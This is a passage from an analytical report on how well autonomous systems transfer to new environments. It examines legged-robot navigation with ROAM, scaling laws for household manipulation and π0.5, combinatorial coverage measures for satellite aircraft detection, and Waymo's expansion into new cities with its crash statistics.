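Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from experience in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*. A person with no practice can steer a walking robot through complex places by remote control, so the robot's legs are evidently good enough and it lacks judgment. In *SOLO*, a human with a joystick supplied that judgment during the humanoid's 1.5 km walk.

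To supply it, they built ROAM, which adds a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text from the internet. The model labels what is in the robot's camera images and assigns each thing a risk from 0 to 1. Other software marks these risks on a map, and two policies trained in simulation choose the local path and move the legs. RACER-era vehicles could learn how difficult terrain was by driving over it, but a robot can't learn the risk of a lake by walking into it.

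Using ROAM, the robot walked 10.1 km down from the Gornergrat, above Zermatt, and was autonomous 96.7% of the time. The operator made two major interventions, both at construction zones. In one, the model recognised a fence but the mapping software did not mark it properly, and the robot walked into it. In the other, the robot was heading onto dangerous ground that the software could not distinguish from the path. On a 2.38 km walk around a lake, the Seealpsee, the robot was autonomous 97.5% of the time. Miki, Schmid and colleagues credit ROAM with keeping the robot out of the water, but an operator had to halt it once as it approached the edge. The other intervention they describe was at a turnstile that the robot could not physically pass.

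None of these four interventions was for a fall, which is good evidence for the objection. As with PerceptOR's 90%, the small share of time when a human had to intervene included the moments that could have ended the mission.

A comparison on a 1.2 km campus course also supports this. A system that judged ground only by its shape got stuck in bushes, stepped on the leg of a mannequin lying on the path and walked into a mock construction site. ROAM avoided all three, and read a warning sign to find its way around the site. But ROAM's developers designed the course around hazards that require understanding the scene, and each system completed it only once.

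Judgment can also transfer to unfamiliar places, though here it was less dependable than the walking. ROAM had no training data from either trail, yet it kept to the path past cows and private pastures. Its judgment came from a far broader range of scenes than any team could record on foot, but it worked only because separate software handled the geometry. In a test on 27 images, 99.1% of ROAM's planned path lay on safe ground, compared with 67% to 71% when the model drew the path itself.

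Ground that is safe for one robot may be dangerous for another, so *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) makes separate predictions for wheeled and legged machines. It also reports that earlier methods struggled with terrains that look alike but differ physically. For humanoids, researchers may be using the wrong measures of difficulty. *STATE-NAV* (2025) points out that nobody has validated common ones, such as traction and energy use, as predictors of whether a two-legged robot will fall.

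ROAM has limits that would matter to an army. It needs a route in advance, it used a model that ran on remote servers, and its developers tested it mostly in daylight. It also can't reliably tell thin ice or deep mud from safer ground by sight, and the walking policy can detect the difference only after the robot has stepped onto the ice or mud.

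## Household robots tested in homes they have never seen

A robot that has learned in many places should perform better in a new one, but the tests described so far don't show how much better, because none of them varied the number of places. Two groups of researchers have varied it, using robot arms that handle household objects. These arms suit the experiment because they can repeat a chore many times a day, and a failure usually does no more harm than dropping a bottle.

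### From one training environment to 32

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) used imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy human demonstrations. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could visit many places without bringing a robot.

The study had two main tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours from it into a mug and puts it down on a coaster. The testers left the cap on the bottle, so a pour counted as perfect if the mouth of the bottle was inside the mug. In the other task, the robot picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward.

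For each task, the researchers collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments and tested every policy in eight new ones, with new objects and five runs per environment. In total, they recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and did more than 15,000 test runs.

To keep the comparison fair, they also ran all the policies in shuffled order at each starting position, and the tester scored each run without knowing which policy had produced it. Each step of a task earned 0 to 3 points, and the score is the share of the maximum possible points.

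| Training environments | Pouring | Mouse | Mouse, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The fitted curve is a power law for the gap between the score S and a perfect 1:

1 − S = β · n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training environments. For the mouse task, β is 1.263 and α is 0.683. With 32 environments, the formula gives a gap of 1.263 × 32^(−0.683) = 0.118, or a score of 0.88. Each doubling of n multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62, which is a 38% reduction. So 64 environments should give a gap of 0.074 and a score of 0.93. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environments, a prediction they leave for others to check.

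That prediction is fragile. The curve is well above the measured scores at four and eight environments and below the score at 32, and it gives an impossible negative score for a single environment. If we fit the same formula to only the last three points, reaching 0.99 takes about 175 environments. There could also be a floor on the error that more environments won't lower, and if it is above 0.01, the policy will never reach 0.99. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but six points were too few to estimate the floor.

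The exponent also depends on the task. When the researchers kept the object the same and varied only the place, each doubling of the number of places cut the gap by 44% for pouring and by 28% for the mouse task. A developer therefore can't use the curve measured on one chore to plan another.

### More places or more practice

Robots trained on about 450 demonstrations from four environments scored 0.59 on pouring and 0.39 on the mouse task. When the researchers spread about the same number of demonstrations over 32 environments, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.85. A robot learns little new from extra demonstrations in one kitchen, just as extra test runs at one site add little evidence.

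Once each environment had enough demonstrations, adding more didn't help. With 32 environments, going from about 57 demonstrations in each to about 114 changed the pouring score from 0.92 to 0.88 and the mouse score from 0.93 to 0.92. Lin and colleagues recommend 50 demonstrations per environment for tasks of this difficulty and expect that more dexterous tasks may need more.

However, the robot's vision network had already learned from a large collection of images before it learned from the demonstrations. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so thirty-two environments were enough only because of this earlier training.

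Lin and colleagues also tried a quicker alternative to testing the robot in many places, but found it unreliable. Without running the robot, they checked how closely the policy's planned movements matched a few human demonstrations recorded in the new place. One way of training the vision network gave a smaller error in this comparison than another (0.0049 against 0.0060) but a much lower score on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90).

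### Success in each place

The researchers then applied their recipe to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for both in an afternoon. These are the success rates in the eight test environments, with five runs in each:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 80% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 85% |
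| Mouse | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Towel | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Charger | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The mean success rates are impressive for an afternoon's work, but results varied between environments. In environment 2, the robot failed to pour in three of five runs. This could be bad luck. If the true success rate were 85% everywhere, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the eight environments had two or fewer successes in five runs. A buyer with a difficult room would want to know about it, but five runs are too few to distinguish a difficult room from bad luck.

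Some of the success criteria are also lenient. In the charger task, a run can count as a success even if the gripper hits the power strip on the way.

### A robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has tested robots on longer chores in real homes. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command into motor commands. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms.

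The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere:

- arms fixed to a surface in many other homes, which were easier to transport than the wheeled robots
- many types of robot working in laboratories
- images and text from the web, with captions, questions and the positions of objects
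- robot recordings in which people had labelled each step, such as "pick up the pillow"

In a second phase, the developers added examples in which a person had talked the robot through a chore step by step.

The model works in two stages. Given a command c, such as "clean the bedroom", and an observation o from its cameras and joints, it first writes down a short subtask s and then chooses a movement a:

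π(a, s | o, c) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, c)

The command affects the robot's movement only through the chosen subtask, so the robot can fail by choosing a bad subtask or by carrying out a good one badly. Black and colleagues report both kinds of failure. The robot sometimes chose badly when putting things away, opening and closing a drawer several times. It also had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open, and its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe.

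In a test of how much the choice of subtasks mattered, the robot did slightly worse when an expert chose them than when the model did. This suggests that most of the remaining errors were in handling objects, whereas the walking robots were better at walking than at making decisions. The expert may also have chosen instructions that the robot was worse at following.

### Three homes and some mock rooms

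Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. In each home, they had it attempt three chores ten times each: putting dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket. They report that it succeeded consistently. To compare models, they used mock kitchens and bedrooms and added bed-making. All the chores were in the training data, so the tests covered new places but not new skills.

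The scores are percentages of points, which these rules determine:

| Chore | What earns a point | Maximum | An unfinished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | lifting each of four dishes; putting each in the sink | 8 | lifts all four but drops them on the floor: 50% |
| Drawer | lifting the item; opening the drawer; putting the item in; closing the drawer | 4 | leaves the drawer open: 75% |
| Laundry | picking up the garment; getting it into or onto the basket; getting it fully inside | 3 | leaves a sleeve hanging out: 67% |
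| Bed | covering the sheets; placing each of two pillows; a very neat blanket; very neat pillows | 5 | makes the bed untidily: 60% |

Partial credit helps developers distinguish a robot that nearly finishes from one that never starts, but it is ambiguous for users. An average of 75% on the drawer chore could mean the robot finished three runs in four and did nothing in the other, or that it left the drawer open every time. The rules also deduct no points for a broken plate, so a robot that drops four dishes on the floor still gets half the score of a perfect one.

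Black and colleagues also removed cancelled runs from the results, including those they cancelled because the robot had failed. A household can't remove those.

### Comparison with a model that knew the test homes

The developers then trained models on data that the wheeled robots had collected in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. They gave every model the same number of distinct training samples, so models with more locations did not also have more data. Average performance in the mock rooms generally improved as the number of locations grew, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, though the chores here were much longer.

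The researchers also trained a model on data from the test rooms. Its performance provides an estimate of how well the robot could do in a familiar place, a baseline that LAGR and SubT lacked. The model trained on data from 104 locations did about as well, so collecting data in the test rooms first would have helped little on average with these chores.

This is the most direct measurement of transfer among the cases so far, but it is imprecise. The standard test was 40 runs per model, ten for each chore. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, which is a guess, two averages of 40 runs could differ by 0.13 by chance. A real drop of 0.10 in new homes could easily go unnoticed, especially because the runs took place in only four rooms.

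A robot can also match the baseline without being good. If both models score 80%, the remaining 20% is not a problem of transfer, and training on another hundred homes may not fix it. A buyer needs to know how far the robot falls short of a perfect score, which Lin and colleagues measure, as well as how far it falls short of a robot trained in the test room, which this comparison shows.

Black and colleagues trained another model on data from the test rooms, but without the web images or the data from other robots. It did significantly worse than the full model trained without data from those rooms.

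Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post about the same model, gives percentages for a simpler test in two unseen kitchens. The robot had to pick one named object from five and put it in a drawer or a sink. The testers placed the named object further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the command would pick the right object only about 20% of the time.

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
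|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, but the two columns come from different sets of objects. The unfamiliar ones went only into the drawer, so that test may have been easier. It is safer to compare the models within each column. Without the web data, the robot lost almost nothing on familiar kinds of object but 20 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. Testing only with familiar objects would therefore have missed the benefit of the web data.

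Similarly, when the developers left out the web data, performance fell sharply on the drawer chore, where the robot has to recognise many kinds of object, but only a little on the dishes.

### Newer models and outside tests

Physical Intelligence released a successor in April 2026. According to the company's announcement post, *π0.7* (2026), the model can follow varied instructions in unseen environments, including chores with several kitchen appliances, and can get a robot to fold laundry without any data of that robot doing so. The company describes this as the first signs of "compositional generalization", the ability to recombine skills from different tasks. If the claim holds up, this ability would help with new combinations of familiar conditions. The Decoder's article *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* is more guarded.

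These are still mostly the developer's claims about its own model. Physical Intelligence chose the homes for π0.5, wrote the scoring rules and ran the tests. It had good reason to be fair, since it wanted to know what worked, but a team that picks three homes will probably not pick one that is hard for a robot to work in, such as one with a cluttered hallway and a dog.

Customers have started to choose some of the conditions robots work in. A partner company writes on Physical Intelligence's website that its robots fold laundry for customers in laundromats and homes, so they must handle widely varying garments. Physical Intelligence says that since October 2026, customers in a trial programme have also been able to upload their own data, train its latest models further and run them on their own robots. For these customers, the relevant evidence is how well the model adapts.

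Outside researchers are working on shared tests. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists RoboArena, which distributes real-world tests of general-purpose robot models, and AutoEval, which automates such tests. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) evaluates robustness at each stage of long household tasks, which could show where in a chore a robot starts to fail.

Shared tests have given some idea of what makes a new home difficult for a robot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that generalist policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. A kitchen with unfamiliar wallpaper may therefore be easier for a robot than one that looks familiar but has a lower counter. The paper also notes that benchmarks for these policies focus on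 unfamiliar conditions rather than repeatability, speed or safety.

### When a failure can hurt someone

A tidying robot can fail often and still be worth having. If it attempts 20 chores a day and succeeds at 90% of them, it leaves two for a person to do, and these may be as small as picking up a sock. The robot can also try again. A second attempt would raise its success rate to 99% if the attempts were independent, but they often won't be, since a robot that fails to grip a drawer handle once will probably fail again.

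If one failure in a thousand injures someone, for example because the robot drops a knife or knocks over a hot pan, a household with two failures a day would have an injury about every 500 days. Across 100,000 such households, that would be 200 injuries a day, even if the robot completed every failed task on a second attempt. Raising the success rate to 99% would still leave 20 a day.

Tests on the scale of π0.5's are too small to show that a robot rarely injures people. Even if 40 runs were independent and nobody was hurt in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be 7.2% per run. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an injury, spread over many homes, with children and pets in at least some of them.

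More training homes won't close the gap by themselves either. If Lin and colleagues' curve for the mouse task is extended, shrinking the gap to one in a million would take more than 800 million environments. The curve isn't reliable that far out, and it measures lost points rather than injuries, but no developer is going to collect data on anything like that scale.

Developers of a robot that can injure people therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the learned model being right, such as a limit on the arm's force or a sensor that stops the arm on contact. π0.5 had no collision detection. Testers can check a force limit in a laboratory, and the result will hold in most kitchens because the limit doesn't depend on how the room looks. They should also count collisions and dropped objects separately from finished chores, since a robot can hit someone and still finish a chore. A household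 robot has an advantage over an aircraft in flight because it can usually stop where it is.

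## Aircraft detection moved from southern to northern California

The household robots' developers tested how well a model transferred by running it in new homes. An air force can't hold trials over hostile country before flying there, so it would like to predict the loss of performance from data it already has. Researchers at three universities in Virginia tried to do this for a program that detects whether a satellite image contains an aircraft.

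The Planes-net case study uses 32,000 images of California, each 20 pixels square. Kuhn's NIST slides, *Assured Autonomy*, list 21,151 from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north. A move within California looks mild compared with a move from tundra to jungle, where anyone would expect trouble, as Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) remark in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*.

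### A loss in one direction only

Cody, Adams and Beling trained a classifier only on southern images. It correctly classified nearly 98% of the southern images held back for testing, but only about 85% of the northern ones. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, slides from the year before by Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), reports a smaller drop in accuracy. The southern classifier in those slides scored 93% in the north, five points short of the 98% the team wanted.

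One classifier did much worse in the north than the other, although both learned from essentially the same images. The networks or the training presumably caused the difference. This limits what anyone can predict from images alone, because comparing the two regions' images gives the same prediction for both classifiers.

The researchers also tested a classifier trained on northern images, and Kuhn reports that it did no worse in the south, though he gives no accuracy figures for that test. He points out that this seems backwards, because it had only half as much training data as the southern classifier. Models in ALTER, the off-road perception system, also transferred better in one direction than the other between forest and dry hills.

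### Counting new combinations

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that could explain the asymmetry. It starts from a table in which each row is an image and each column is a condition, such as terrain or time of day. Someone chooses a combination size, t, and lists every combination of t values that occurs in the target data (from the new place). The measure is the share of those combinations that never occur in the source data (from the old place):

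SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The abbreviation stands for set difference combinatorial coverage. T_t and S_t are the sets of combinations in the target and the source, the backslash means "in the target but not in the source", and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. A result of 0 means the source contains every combination in the target, and 1 means it contains none of them.

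Suppose the source data come from a desert on a dry day, a desert on a dry night and a forest on a dry day. The target is a forest on a dry night.

| Size t | Combinations in the target | New ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forest; night; dry | none | 0 |
| 2 | forest-night; forest-dry; night-dry | forest-night | 1/3 |
| 3 | forest-night-dry | forest-night-dry | 1 |

The system has operated in forests, at night and in dry weather, but never in a forest at night. Checking pairs of conditions reveals this gap, whereas the move would pass a checklist of single conditions.

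The measure also depends on the direction of the move. The three source rows contain seven different pairs, and the forest at night contains only two of them (forest-dry and night-dry). If a system had learned only in the forest at night and then moved to the source conditions, the difference would therefore be 5/7.

The choice of t matters a great deal, as the table shows. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites studies of ordinary software in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. That is a reason to start with pairs, but a learned vision model may not fail in the same way.

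Larger combinations also need far more data. Twelve conditions with three values each produce 594 possible pairs but 192,456 possible combinations of five. Any dataset will lack many of those larger combinations by chance, even if nothing about the place has changed. A tester who uses large combinations should therefore also calculate the difference between two random halves of the source data, and compare it with the difference between the source data and the new place.

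### What the southern images lacked

For Planes-net, the researchers described each image by twelve numbers, the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided the range of each number into three equal bins and paired each bin with each label, "plane" or "no plane", which makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
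| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The northern set had half as many images as the southern set but contained more of the possible pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the result. Eight pairs in the northern images were new to the southern classifier, while only one pair in the southern images was new to the northern classifier.

All eight involve aircraft, four in dark images and four in images with unusually varied colour or brightness. The southern images without aircraft included every bin of every number, so a list of single values would have shown no difference between the regions.

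This is a plausible explanation of the asymmetry, but weak evidence that the measure can predict such asymmetries. The researchers already knew which direction had gone badly when they looked for an explanation. They also had only one pair of regions, so a useless measure would still have had an even chance of showing the larger difference for that direction.

A more practical problem is that the calculation used the labels of the northern images. An analyst who has labelled images from the new place can run the classifier on them and count its errors. The measure saves work only if it doesn't need labels. Cody, Adams and colleagues suggest one such use in their slides. Before a mission, planners may have no images of the target but know the terrain and the camera angle, which they could compare with the conditions in the training data. Military planners would probably value this use most,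 but the California figures don't test it.

### Retraining with about 150 images

According to the same slides, the researchers also added northern images to the training data. They chose some images at random and others because they contained combinations of five values that were missing from the south.

| Training data | Northern images added | Accuracy in the north |
|---|---|---|
| South only | 0 | 93% |
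| South plus random northern images | 146 or 157 | 95% |
| South plus images with new combinations that include the label | 146 | 96% |
| South plus images with any new combination | 157 | 97% |
| South, then further training on 80% of the northern images | about 8,700 | 98% |

On these figures, 157 well-chosen images, less than 1% of the size of the southern training set, recovered most of the lost accuracy. That would be very useful to a team with little time to collect data.

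The comparison with random images may overstate the measure's benefit, however. The researchers tested each classifier on the northern images they had not added to its training, so adding the images with new combinations also removed them from the test. Those may have been the hardest images in the north. If the original classifier had got all 157 wrong, removing them would have raised its accuracy from 93% to 94.4% without any retraining. Removing random images would not change its accuracy on average. So up to 1.4 points of the two-point advantage over random images could come from an easier test, and the one-point advantage of the 146 images could disappear. Testing all the classifiers on the same northern images would have avoided this problem.

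### Measuring distance instead

Cody, Adams and Beling tried a different prediction that needs neither labels nor a list of conditions. They used a neural network to compress each image and reduced the result to two numbers. They then fitted a smooth probability distribution to groups of 100 images and calculated how far apart the distributions were. The measure they used was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

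KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the distributions P and Q give to outcome i.

The idea comes from learning theory, where a model's error in a new place is roughly at most its error in the old place, plus the distance between the data from the two places, plus a constant. This is only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove that a model will do badly.

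The average distance between two groups of southern images was 5.60, and between a southern and a northern group it was 5.97. The distance rose by 7% while the error rate rose about sevenfold. Cody, Adams and Beling suggest that operators could use such distances to make "go, no go" decisions about deployment, but an operator who saw 5.97 instead of 5.60 would probably have deployed the classifier in the north. They say the small increase in distance matches a slight drop in accuracy, but elsewhere they say a drop of that size would amount to failure in defence work.

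The distances were more informative about groups of images within the north. On average, northern aircraft images that the classifier missed were about twice as far from the southern aircraft images (1.99) as those it recognised (0.94). A system might therefore use distance to flag individual images it may misclassify, though these averages don't show how many correctly classified images it would also flag.

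Another case in the paper shows how comparing data can be falsely reassuring. A classifier detected damage in a hydraulic actuator with 98% accuracy, but did little better than guessing after engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), readings from the healthy actuator before and after the rebuild were 0.22 apart, while readings from the damaged one were 0.54 apart. In the field, engineers usually have only healthy readings, so they would see the small change and miss the large one. Data from a peaceful week in a new place could mislead a drone operator in the same way.

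### Do new combinations cause more errors?

An image can contain a new combination and still be easy to classify. For example, dark ground under a parked aircraft may not affect a classifier that has learned to recognise aircraft by their shape. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether new combinations tend to cause errors.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that in one such experiment, on handwritten digits, accuracy was higher for test images whose combinations all occurred in the training data. But the usefulness of these measures varies a lot between datasets. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to reduce that variation with metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of different classes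 lie further apart. They used the axes of the transformed data, each divided into five bins, as the conditions instead of the original features.

They used six small public datasets, on wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale, with 178 to 3,810 examples each. They split each dataset at random ten times and trained three kinds of classifier. For each classifier, they calculated the set difference separately for the test examples it got right and those it got wrong. They took a bigger gap between the two results to mean that the measure predicted errors better.

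Six datasets and three combination sizes gave 18 cases. In 10 of them, at least one of three metric learning methods produced a bigger gap than the original features. The best method made no significant difference in five cases and did worse in the other three, all on the rice data. This count favors metric learning because it uses the best of three methods in each case, while a tester in the field would have to pick one in advance.

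The study's methods give other reasons to be cautious. Cody and Freeman ran metric learning on all the data, including the labels of the test examples, which nobody has before moving a system to a new place. Their random splits also don't represent such a move. And they reversed the set difference, counting the training combinations missing from the test examples, because this correlated better with error.

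That reversal may produce a gap by itself. A small group of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it will be missing more of the training combinations. A fairly accurate classifier makes few errors, so they will show a larger difference even if they are random. Cody and Freeman found that the gap grew with accuracy, as it would if this effect were producing it. Comparing equal numbers of right and wrong answers would remove this effect.

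Metric learning also loses much of the original measure's appeal. If the missing combination is "forest at night", a tester knows where to go and when, but a missing combination of two transformed axes doesn't provide that information.

### Choosing the conditions

The measure can count only the conditions recorded in the table. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. The training data had no huskies in snow. The measure would reveal that gap if the table included the background of each photograph, but not if it included only the animal's size and colour.

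Adding every conceivable condition is a poor solution because irrelevant ones add combinations that don't matter. The same slides describe an experiment to find out which conditions matter, using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. For one condition at a time, the researchers left some values out of the training data, trained a new model from scratch and compared its results on images with and without those values. Image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. Season affected only how many it found, and camera angle had no clear effect on either. This method is much better than guessing, but it requires many rounds of training, and the results may differ for another model.

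Someone also has to decide where one value ends and the next begins. If "night" includes dusk, a system that has worked only at dusk will appear to have worked at night. Because the measure records only whether a combination is present, one photograph of a forest at night counts as much as ten thousand. Counting how often each combination appears may not be a simple fix. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that skewed data could raise or lower performance and that adding more data might not correct the effect.

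### From classifiers to complete systems

Planes-net tested a classifier on single images, whereas a drone flying past an aircraft may get several chances to recognise it, or may act on a mistake before it gets another look. The drone's performance also depends on the order in which conditions occur and on how the rest of the autonomy stack handles a wrong detection, which can't be measured with single images.

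No known test from 2025 or 2026 used the measure to predict how a complete autonomous system would perform in a new place. The closest recent work is on collision avoidance for aircraft. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined VerticalCAS, which advises pilots on climbing and descending to avoid another aircraft. They divided conditions such as the height difference and the time until the aircraft are closest into bins, then checked which combinations occurred in 1.97 million rows of simulation data. They also discarded combinations that could not physically lead to a collision, such as a large height difference a few seconds before the aircraft pass. This cut the number to check by about 60%.

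Stefani and colleagues' method lists gaps that engineers can fill with new simulations, but it doesn't test transfer. They say that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. VerticalCAS is also an unusually favourable case. The software uses only five numbers to choose its advice, so the table of conditions can be complete, which isn't possible for a camera that looks at a forest.

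Testing the measure fairly would take relatively little effort, at least for classifiers. The real images in RarePlanes come from 112 locations in 22 countries. Researchers could train a separate model on each of several countries, rank every move between those countries by its share of new combinations, and publish the ranking before measuring any accuracy. If accuracy consistently fell more on moves with a larger share of new combinations, the measure would have some predictive value, and the next step would be to try it on a drone.

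## Robotaxis entering new cities

The Planes-net study could compare only two regions, while Waymo is moving its cars between many. Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025) and served 15 metropolitan areas a year later (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Driverless-car companies in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check some of what happens after each move.

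### Before the first passenger

Waymo's cars arrived in Minneapolis in November 2025 with people driving them. Under the plan described in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), these drivers map the city and collect data about its roads. The software then drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel, first downtown and later farther out. Two weeks later, Waymo (2025) announced that it was going to Baltimore and promised to follow the same steps it had taken in its first five cities.

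Waymo's post *Safe, Routine, Ready* says the company also compares how its software drives in the new city with "a proven baseline", presumably its performance in cities it already serves. If the comparison reveals local peculiarities, engineers refine the software, check the change in simulation and on the road, and include it in a regular release.

In the next stage, the cars drive without the specialist on board. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon do this in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees riding at first. Denver's service launched in September. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo began offering rides to people from a waiting list in February and let anyone book in August.

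Moving in stages limits the harm if the software drives badly. It also means that the city is no longer unfamiliar when the first passenger gets in, because Waymo has mapped it and may have changed the software to suit it. A good first month of service is therefore evidence that Waymo can adapt to a new city. Measuring transfer would require knowing how well the software drove when it first took over from the human drivers, before any refinement. Waymo's comparison with its baseline should provide that figure, but the post doesn't report the results.

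The comparison can also reveal only conditions that occur during it. If a city's streets flood on three random days a year, the chance that three months of testing include no such day is e^(−0.75), or 47%. The chance is higher if the floods come in spring and the testing is in winter. In San Antonio, the service opened to passengers in February, two months before the April flood.

### Fewer changes in each city

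Waymo writes in the same post that local nuances are "becoming fewer with every city", but doesn't say how many changes any city needed, how much local driving those changes took or how much they helped.

The claim is plausible because software that has learned from five cities has encountered more kinds of junction than software that has learned from one, and the household robots did better in new homes as the number of training homes grew. But the number of changes could also fall because the new cities resemble the old ones. The post announces driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, all southern cities with mild winters. Software that needs few changes in Orlando after Miami could still need many in Minneapolis. Engineers opening several cities within weeks might also find fewer peculiarities because they have less time to look.

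Waymo could settle much of this by listing its cities in order of entry, with the specialist's takeovers per thousand miles in the first week and the number of changes engineers then made. If the claim is right, both numbers should fall over successive cities and stay low when the company enters a city unlike the others.

### Crash rates in five cities

Waymo publishes much more about crashes. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the safety page of Waymo, which compares their crashes with those of human drivers. These are the figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

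| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. It gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

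The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human and Waymo data include almost no driving in snow.

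The percentages in the last column are a poor guide to transfer, because they depend as much on the local drivers as on Waymo. San Francisco has the largest reduction because people there have far more injury crashes than people in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate there only equals its average. Waymo's own rates are more informative about the software. They vary by a factor of 1.7 between cities, while the human rates vary by a factor of 3.4.

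That is good evidence that the cars avoid injuries about equally well in each of these cities. The evidence is weakest for Atlanta, where the rate corresponds to about seven crashes. The true rate there could easily be from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even the top of that range is far below the human rate.

There is much less evidence on serious injuries in Atlanta. Waymo reports a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

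### Company figures and independent ones

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. The largest peer-reviewed crash comparison that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The later figures are the company's own updates, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo also cites a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles.

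Waymo's posts are less careful than the papers. In the post announcing its latest figures, Waymo claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. That number is the estimated difference between Waymo's injury crashes and those of human drivers, and Waymo assumes at least one injured person per crash. Because the human benchmark is an estimate, 841 can't be a minimum.

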